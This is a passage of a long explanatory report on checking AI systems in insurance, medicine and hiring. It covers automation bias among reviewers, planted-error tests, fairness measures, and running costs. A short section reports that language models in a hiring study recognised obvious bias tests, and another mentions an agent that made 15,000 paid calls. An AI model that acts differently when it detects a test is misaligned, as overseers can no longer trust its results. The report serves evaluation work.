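Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval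 from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit depends on the ratings being right, so the insurer would have to test the warning system as well.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The study compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an imaginary target-identification task. Everyone made a first judgment, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may explain this, but the study could not separate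 the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that applies to claims, improving Product A could make its reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed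 AI advice, not how a real product performs in a clinic.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming but less direct. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not, and could not reliably tell them apart. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

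### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms rely on abilities that people mostly lack. He thinks such rules can do harm because an agency can point to the human reviewer to justify a system it could not otherwise defend. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

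*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar argument about organisations in general. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change the outcome. It recommends testing reviewers' actual power, for example by examining the quality of their overrides. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle.

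The insurer can estimate its capacity to review claims. If an assessor needs 20 minutes per claim, 650 flagged claims a month take about 217 hours. One reviewer with 150 working hours would have less than 14 minutes for each. The reviewer might still clear the queue every month, and the insurer's records would then show a human decision on every claim. But a reviewer without enough time is a poor safeguard, regardless of who is responsible for the mistakes.

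Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a reviewer but no check on what the reviewer achieves. It gives less reason to reject a process designed and tested as a whole.

### A division of work that found more cancers

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested such a process. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a process in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists.

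| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not.

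The higher sensitivity is an improvement in detection, but it does not measure how many women benefited. Lund University reports 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm.

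The trial is nevertheless good evidence that people and AI can work well together, even in the field where Dratsch and colleagues found strong automation bias. In the Swedish process, the score determined how much human attention an examination received but never settled a case, and at least one radiologist read every image. The researchers also measured what the whole process found and missed, with two years of follow-up.

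The insurer could use Product A in a similar way, sending the highest-scoring claims to two reviewers who work separately, other flagged claims to one reviewer, and a random sample of the rest to an assessor. Its staff would still review less than the Swedish radiologists did, because no one would read most of the claims. Leaving a claim unread is easier to defend when the result is a payment than when it is a refusal.

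### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The most direct way for an insurer to find out which errors its reviewers catch is to give them errors it already knows about. Suppose the reviewers decide every flagged claim. The insurer takes 50 claims that Product A wrongly flagged in earlier months and that two senior assessors have since confirmed as payable. It puts copies with new names and dates into the normal queue, where the reviewers cannot tell them from live claims, and blocks any resulting letters or payments. The insurer should choose the 50 at random from the known wrong flags, because a set of unusually easy errors would greatly overstate how many errors the reviewers catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of defects caught ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

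In a hypothetical result, reviewers release 18 of the 50 wrongly flagged claims and refuse the other 32, so they catch 36% of the wrong flags. If they do equally well on live claims, about 314 of the month's 490 wrong flags will become refusals. Because the sample is small, the approximate 95% interval for that rate runs from 23% to 49%, or about 250 to 380 wrong refusals a month.

The insurer also has to plant improper claims, because a reviewer who released every claim would catch every wrong flag. Suppose reviewers refuse 40 of 50 such claims, or 80%.

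| | Flagged by Product A | Refused after review | Released after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| Sound claims | 490 | 314 | 176 |
| Total | 650 | 442 | 208 |

About 25% of the flagged claims were improper. Among the claims that reviewers refused, the share was 29% (128 of 442), still far below the 75% threshold. At $900 for each wrong refusal and $300 for each wrong payment, the month's errors cost about $304,000, including payments on the 40 improper claims that Product A never flagged. Paying all 10,000 claims without checks would cost $60,000 in errors.

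The insurer can use the same costs to set a standard before the test. If reviewers keep refusing 80% of the improper claims, they prevent 128 wrong payments, worth $38,400. That covers at most 42 wrong refusals, so reviewers would have to release at least 448 of the 490 wrongly flagged claims, or 91%, for the process to do better than paying every claim. This calculation excludes the reviewers' salaries.

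If the reviewers fall short, the insurer needs to know whether the flags are misleading them or the claims are hard to judge. It can give the same planted claims, without the flags, to a second group of reviewers. If that group releases many more of the sound claims, the flags are probably the problem, and the insurer could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the flag. If both groups do badly, reviewers may need more time, better training or access to the hospital's records. Either way, the insurer should repeat the test with new claims after making the change. Until reviewers meet the standard, it should not let them refuse claims based on a flag.

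## Measuring bias between groups

Product A wrongly flags 5% of sound claims overall, but the rate could differ widely between groups of patients. To check, the insurer chooses which groups to compare and which harm to count, establishes the true outcomes, and calculates error rates for each group. It then tests whether chance could explain any difference, looks for the cause, and decides what to change.

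### Wrong flags by language

In this invented example, the insurer compares claims filed in English with claims filed in Spanish because it suspects that Product A works poorly on translated documents. It measures harm by counting wrong flags, which delay payment and may lead to wrong refusals.

The insurer can't treat its reviewers' everyday decisions as the true outcomes, because the reviewers refused most of the sound claims in the test with planted errors. Instead, senior assessors re-examine the 650 flagged claims, mixed with unflagged ones so that the assessors can't tell which were flagged. To calculate false-positive rates, the insurer can count the remaining unflagged claims as sound, because so few of them are improper. It has to use random audits to estimate how many improper claims the system missed in each group.

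| | Filed in English | Filed in Spanish | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Improper claims flagged | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Sound claims | 7,840 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Sound claims flagged | 314 | 176 | 490 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Precision | 29% | 15% | 25% |

Product A is 2.25 times as likely to flag a sound claim filed in Spanish as one filed in English. The overall rate hides this because 80% of the sound claims are in English. (The counts of 314 and 176 match figures from the test of reviewers only by coincidence.)

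### How many claims the comparison needs

The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 7,840 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,960) ≈ 0.0068

so the approximate 95% interval is 3.7 to 6.3 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation.

A smaller insurer might have too few claims to notice the same gap. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a gap of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of sound claims needed in each group is then

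*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.04)² ≈ 377

or about 380. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Smaller gaps need far more data. To distinguish 4% from 5%, the insurer would need about 6,700 sound claims in each group.

Comparing missed claims is harder still, because only improper claims can be used. To detect that Product A catches 80% of improper claims in one group and 70% in the other, the insurer would need about 290 improper claims from each group. Only 40 a month come from Spanish-speaking patients, and the insurer doesn't know about all of those. Hospitals have the same problem. In the benchmark of clinical risk models in *KAISEN* (2026), the median subgroup had 308 patients, but detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 8,000 per group. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic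 Fairness* (2026), standard measures often show bias in small combined groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, when the difference is only noise. An insurer should describe groups that are too small to test as untested, not as fairly treated.

Anterior, which sells software for approving treatments in advance, tested its own product for bias between groups. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared the product's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. Error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference was well inside the company's chosen tolerance of plus or minus 5 percentage points. Only 920 records stated the patient's race or ethnicity. The comparison between those groups had a power of 0.51, and the company called the result inconclusive.

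The test's tolerance is wide for errors this rare. Under the same rule, the insurer's gap would also be inconclusive, because its interval of 3.7 to 6.3 points includes values below 5, yet one group gets wrong flags at more than twice the rate of the other. Anterior's product can only approve a request or send it to a person, so its errors are less harmful than wrong refusals. But the test counts wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals as the same kind of error, although only the referrals delay patients.

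### Three measures of equal treatment

A false-positive rate is one of several quantities that an auditor could compare between groups.

| Measure | Formula | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Share of the group with the good outcome ÷ share in the best-treated group | 94.5% passed unflagged | 89.6% passed unflagged, a ratio of 0.95 |
| Error rates | Sound claims flagged ÷ all sound claims, and improper claims passed ÷ all improper claims | 4% and 20% | 9% and 20% |
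| Calibration | Improper claims with a given score ÷ all claims with that score | 29% improper among flagged claims | 15% improper among flagged claims |

An auditor can calculate the selection-rate ratio from decisions alone, without knowing which were right. US employment regulators have long used it. Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions for small numbers. National Law Review reports that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, but had not yet issued a final rule.

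Product A passes the four-fifths rule easily, with a ratio of 0.95. The ratio is insensitive here because most claims in both groups pass. If an insurer flagged 1% of one group and 10% of another, the ratio would still be 0.91. Comparing the shares flagged, 10.4% and 5.5%, makes the difference much clearer. The rule also doesn't account for good reasons why groups might differ. Selvaraj and colleagues reject equal approval rates as a goal because medical needs, and therefore the right decisions, vary with age and sex.

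Error rates avoid that problem by comparing people whose claims deserve the same outcome. A patient with a sound claim has a reasonable complaint if filing in Spanish more than doubles the risk of being flagged. Calibration matters to the staff who use the scores, because they can apply one cutoff to everyone if a score of 0.3 means the same probability in both groups. Precision among flagged claims is a rougher check of calibration, because it can differ between calibrated groups whose scores are spread differently above the cutoff.

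### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a system generally cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates when base rates differ. The proof rearranges the earlier formula for precision, written here as *v*, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of improper claims caught and *f* for the false-positive rate:

*v* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

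Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms with *f* gives

*v*(1 − *b*)*f* = *bs*(1 − *v*)

*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

If two groups have the same *v* and *s*, *f* can differ only through *b*/(1 − *b*), which is larger for the group with the higher base rate. That group therefore has a higher false-positive rate, unless the product never flags a sound claim, in which case *v* is 1 and *f* is 0 for both groups.

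Suppose Product A had the same precision and catch rate in two groups as it has overall, and that 2% of claims were improper in the first group and 4% in the second. It would wrongly flag 5% of sound claims in the first group and about 10% in the second. To lower the second figure to 5% at the same precision, it would have to catch only 39% of that group's improper claims instead of 80%.

The result explained a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica criticised its unequal error rates for Black and White defendants, while its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right about the figures because, as Chouldechova points out in the shorter 2016 version, a tool that roughly meets Northpointe's standard must have unequal error rates if recorded reoffending differs between the groups.

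Product A has neither equal precision nor equal error rates across the two language groups. The proof does not justify this, because the base rate is 2% in both groups, so both kinds of equality are possible at once.

When base rates differ between groups, someone has to choose which measure of bias to prioritize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases this choice on the harm that errors would cause. If a court is deciding whom to detain, false positives are people held who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates matter most. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, missed cases may matter more. A doctor who uses one cutoff for all patients needs calibrated scores. Product A's flags are supposed to lead only to a second look, but reviewers refuse most of the valid claims it flags, so the insurer should treat wrong flags as the main harm.

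Some philosophers would object to using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) does. One difficulty is that a deployer may need a separate cutoff for each group to equalize the rates, and two people equally likely to be in the wrong would then be treated differently.

Biased labels can distort both the measured error rate and the base rate used to explain it. If investigators had wrongly marked some sound Spanish claims as improper, Product A's flags on those claims would count as correct, and the measured 9% would be too low. The same mistakes would raise the group's apparent base rate and make extra flags look justified. The health programme that used cost as a measure of need also had a biased label. Before accepting a base-rate explanation, an auditor should ask who assigned the labels and whether they examined both groups equally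 closely.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most deployers to build a fair system. Its model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find real problems in a larger share of them, and show less bias than its caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's documents and code, and from analyses the city ran for the reporters on data it could not legally share.

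The developers chose a type of model that people can inspect. It scored each application using 15 facts, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. They trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

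| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. Judging from the figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones had the label "investigation worthy", so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

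The developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among the rest, they did the opposite. On the earlier applications, this gap almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

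Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city shelved the project in November.

The training data contained a high share of cases worth investigating, which probably inflated the scores and caused the extra investigations. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The city had also replaced its old process completely during the pilot, so it could not compare the two processes on the same applicants. It would have learned more by sending a random share of applications through the old process.

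Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Chouldechova proved only that the measures cannot all be equal across groups, and a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Smart Check's failure better supports the narrower conclusion that a correction may work on old cases but not on new ones. The welfare recipients whom the city consulted had objections beyond the statistics and sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

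### Changing only the name

Testers can also look for bias in a language model with paired tests, changing only a name so that it suggests a different race or sex. They don't need to know the right answers. Economists had long tested employers the same way, by sending them matching applications.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. It invited only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points,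 although two of these results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias and later reduced it, but the evidence for a general reversal is weak because only one of their models predates 2024.

Measured bias can vary with the question a model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the résumés differed in more than names, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for between a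 third and three-fifths of the gap. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

Newer models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated, accepted or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups.

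The models also identified obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under different names and asked an open question about the request's purpose, 89% of the answers described a test of bias or fairness. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% of answers mentioned a test of bias or fairness. Deployers should hide their own name tests in the same way, since a perfect result on identical applications may be a poor guide to results on ordinary ones.

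AI models' medical recommendations can also vary with a patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not justify the differences.

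Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less bias than Omar and colleagues. They tested 17 models on pain cases that stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. Their results on opioids were less certain, and their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Their results don't contradict those of Omar and colleagues, because that study also varied income, housing and sexuality and asked for other kinds of advice.

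In the study by Young and Matthews, the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. In one experiment they cite, a clinical agent changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs on an unchanged file. The insurer should therefore rerun the original claims, as in the test with the planted sentence, and suspect bias only if changing the name alters more outcomes than rerunning the unchanged claims does. It should also use several names for each group, because one name may have associations of its own.

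Models that pass a bias test with names may still respond to how someone writes. Dialect tests check for this by changing the wording of a text while keeping its facts the same. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge the traits of people who wrote tweets in African American or standard American English. Bias against African American English appeared whether the models saw the tweets separately or together, and became stronger when the prompt named the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models tested favored standard English when continuing text written in African American English. This gives an insurer reason to test appeal letters in more than one dialect, although continuing a text is not the same as making a decision about a person.

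### What New York's mandatory audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an independent auditor must publish the selection-rate ratio for each race and gender category. Employers decide whether the law covers their tools, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. A job applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

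In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

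Better enforcement would produce more audits, but a selection-rate ratio cannot show whether a tool rejects qualified people in one group more often than in another. Product A would pass an audit based on that ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The insurer should measure the gap between groups in both Product A's flags and the decisions after review, because reviewers may narrow or widen it.

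### Finding the cause and deciding

The insurer still has to explain why Product A wrongly flags so many Spanish claims. Suppose it finds that half of the 1,960 sound Spanish claims included a doctor's letter processed by its translation software. Product A flagged 137 of those 980 claims (14%) and 39 of the other 980 (4%). The translation software often leaves the treatment code blank, and Product A gives higher scores to claims with blank fields.

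Clinics that send such letters may differ in other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that the blank field causes the wrong flags. Staff can test this by entering the missing codes by hand and running Product A on the same claims again. If the rate of wrong flags falls to about 4%, the insurer has found the cause and should repair the software. The repair would prevent about 98 wrong flags a month. If reviewers refuse 64% of sound flagged claims, as they did in the test with planted errors, the repair would also prevent about 63 wrong refusals a month.

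Raising the cutoff for all Spanish claims would also reduce wrong flags, but Product A would then miss more improper claims, and half of the sound Spanish claims never had the problem. Until the software works, staff can keep entering the codes by hand.

The insurer should decide in advance what gap it will accept after the repair. If it allows one group's false-positive rate to be at most 1.25 times the other's, it must be able to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 5%. With four times as many English claims as Spanish ones, that takes about 4,500 sound Spanish claims, or more than two months' worth. A check of 380 claims per group would probably reveal a return of the old gap but could easily miss a smaller gap that still exceeds the limit.

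## Counting what a system costs to run

The seller of Product B charges $0.32 each time the product processes a claim. The insurer must also pay people to review some of the decisions, cover the cost of errors they miss, and test the product again whenever the seller changes it. In the worked example below, where all the figures are invented, the model accounts for less than a tenth of the total cost.

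### What one claim costs

The expected cost of a case is

cost per case = *ak* + *rh* + *eL* + *U*/*N*

| Term | Meaning | Product B | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ak* | Price of one attempt × average number of attempts per case | $0.32 × 1.25 | $0.40 |
| *rh* | Share of cases a person reviews × cost of one review | 30% × $4.00 | $1.20 |
| *eL* | Share of cases still wrong after any review × average cost of such an error | 3% × $60 | $1.80 |
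| *U*/*N* | Monthly upkeep ÷ cases per month | $12,000 ÷ 10,000 | $1.20 |
| Total | | | $4.60 |

The average of 1.25 attempts per decision assumes that one attempt in five breaks off, for instance because a tool fails, and that the harness retries until it gets a decision (1/0.8 = 1.25). Monthly upkeep covers repeated testing ($5,000), monitoring ($4,000) and a reserve for model version changes ($3,000).

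The insurer's existing staff process costs $6.60 per claim, including the cost of staff errors. Leaving those errors out would understate the cost of the process. Compared with this process, Product B saves $2.00 per claim, or $20,000 a month.

The cost per claim depends heavily on volume, because upkeep costs about the same however many claims there are. An insurer with 2,000 claims a month would pay $6.00 per claim for upkeep and $9.40 per claim in total, so it should keep its staff process.

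The $4.00 pays for about six minutes of checking at $40 an hour, not the careful $30 review that would catch every error. Only a test with planted errors can show whether six minutes is enough. Spending $10 on each review instead would add $1.80 per claim, which is as much as all the remaining errors cost. On these figures, $10 reviews could not save money even if they removed every error.

### The error rate at which the saving disappears

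Everything except the remaining errors costs $2.80 per claim. Product B costs the same as the staff process when

2.80 + 60*e* = 6.60

*e* = 3.80 / 60 ≈ 0.063

so the break-even error rate is about 6.3%. At 7%, the errors would cost $4.20 per claim and Product B would cost $7.00, more than the staff.

The insurer can calculate this limit before a trial and then test against it. If 9 of 300 ordinary claims are still wrong after review, the measured rate is 3%, with an approximate 95% interval of 1% to 5%, which is below the limit. If 15 are wrong, the interval is about 2.5% to 7.5%, and the insurer needs a larger sample. The formula counts only errors that remain after review, so the 10% error rate from the deliberately difficult test of policy terms doesn't belong in it.

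The limit also depends on which errors remain. The $60 average could come from 4 wrong refusals in every 100 errors, at $900 each, and 96 smaller mistakes at $25 each. If Product B made 8 wrong refusals in every 100 errors instead, the average would be $95 and the break-even rate would fall to 4%. A measured rate of 3% on 300 claims would then be too imprecise to show whether the true rate is below break-even. The insurer would need about 1,100 claims to measure the rate to within one percentage point.

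### Benchmarks that report cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost, since an agent can often raise its accuracy by making more attempts, which costs more. The paper reported each agent's average cost alongside its average accuracy over five runs on 164 programming problems.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a larger scale, with 9 models and 9 benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. For each benchmark, they identified the agents that no other agent beat on both accuracy and cost. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Paying for more reasoning lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. The models are now old,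 so anyone choosing a model to buy would need to run the comparison again.

A cheaper model such as o4-mini can cost more overall once errors are counted, though a buyer who looked only at the model bill would probably choose it. A model at a fifth of the price would save Product B $0.32 per claim, but an increase of just over half a percentage point in remaining errors would cancel the saving. If the full 3-point difference carried over, the cheaper model would add $1.80 per claim in errors. It would be the better choice for work in which a wrong answer costs almost nothing, such as suggesting search terms.

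The leaderboard also gives some idea of upkeep costs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that an update to OpenAI's interface broke several agents. After either event, the insurer would have to test again. Running an agent through a benchmark is fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 such evaluations at about $46,000, or $190 each. The insurer spends most of its money establishing the right answers. Product B can process the 300 claims in the policy test for $120, but having two assessors carefully review each claim, at $30 per review, costs $18,000. The insurer can reuse the assessors' answers until the policy changes.

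### Cheap and expensive runs of the same task

An agent may finish a task in three steps on one run and thirty on the next, so a single price per task averages very different runs. Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* recommends comparing the cheapest tenth of a workflow's runs with the most expensive tenth, because a monthly invoice doesn't show the difference. Elastic sells monitoring software, but the advice is sound.

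Product B's average of $0.40 could come from 95% of claims at $0.20 and 5% at $4.20. The expensive 5% would then make up more than half the model bill. A pilot with 20 claims would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them, in which case the insurer would budget half of what it needs. The insurer should record the cost of every claim and set a spending limit at which the harness stops and passes the claim to an assessor. That limit would also have stopped the ledger agent that made 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

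### What GitHub's $120,000 paid for

In 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent in a different programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove most of the work, said it used around $120,000 in tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for, and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

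The bill leaves out several terms in the formula. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that Toub's teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, and that no person read all 800,000 lines. Any faults in the unread code will add to the cost later. Engineer's Codex points out that agents are well suited to a rewrite because the old program serves as a specification for the new one, but that they tend to miss behaviour nobody had written down.

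Nobody ran the project without agents, so the size of the saving depends on Toub's estimate. That estimate would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion, because five engineers at a hypothetical $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, over eight times the $120,000 token bill. But Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, also writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. If GitHub would otherwise have kept the old program, the token bill was new spending, and the return on it is the value to GitHub of a faster program.

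### Trials of time saved

A controlled trial avoids relying on one engineer's estimate. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. Dubach recounts that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to rely on staff estimates of time saved.

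METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. The interval around each estimate includes zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks made the benefit look smaller than it was.

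A newer study design gives every participant AI and varies the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result can help a firm decide whether to upgrade, but it can't be compared with the earlier figures for AI against no AI.

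Larger studies measure output instead of time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which access to an early coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers for about four months. Those who adopted the agents completed roughly 24% more pull requests (packages of code changes that a team accepts into a project) than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that counting pull requests does not measure the value they deliver.

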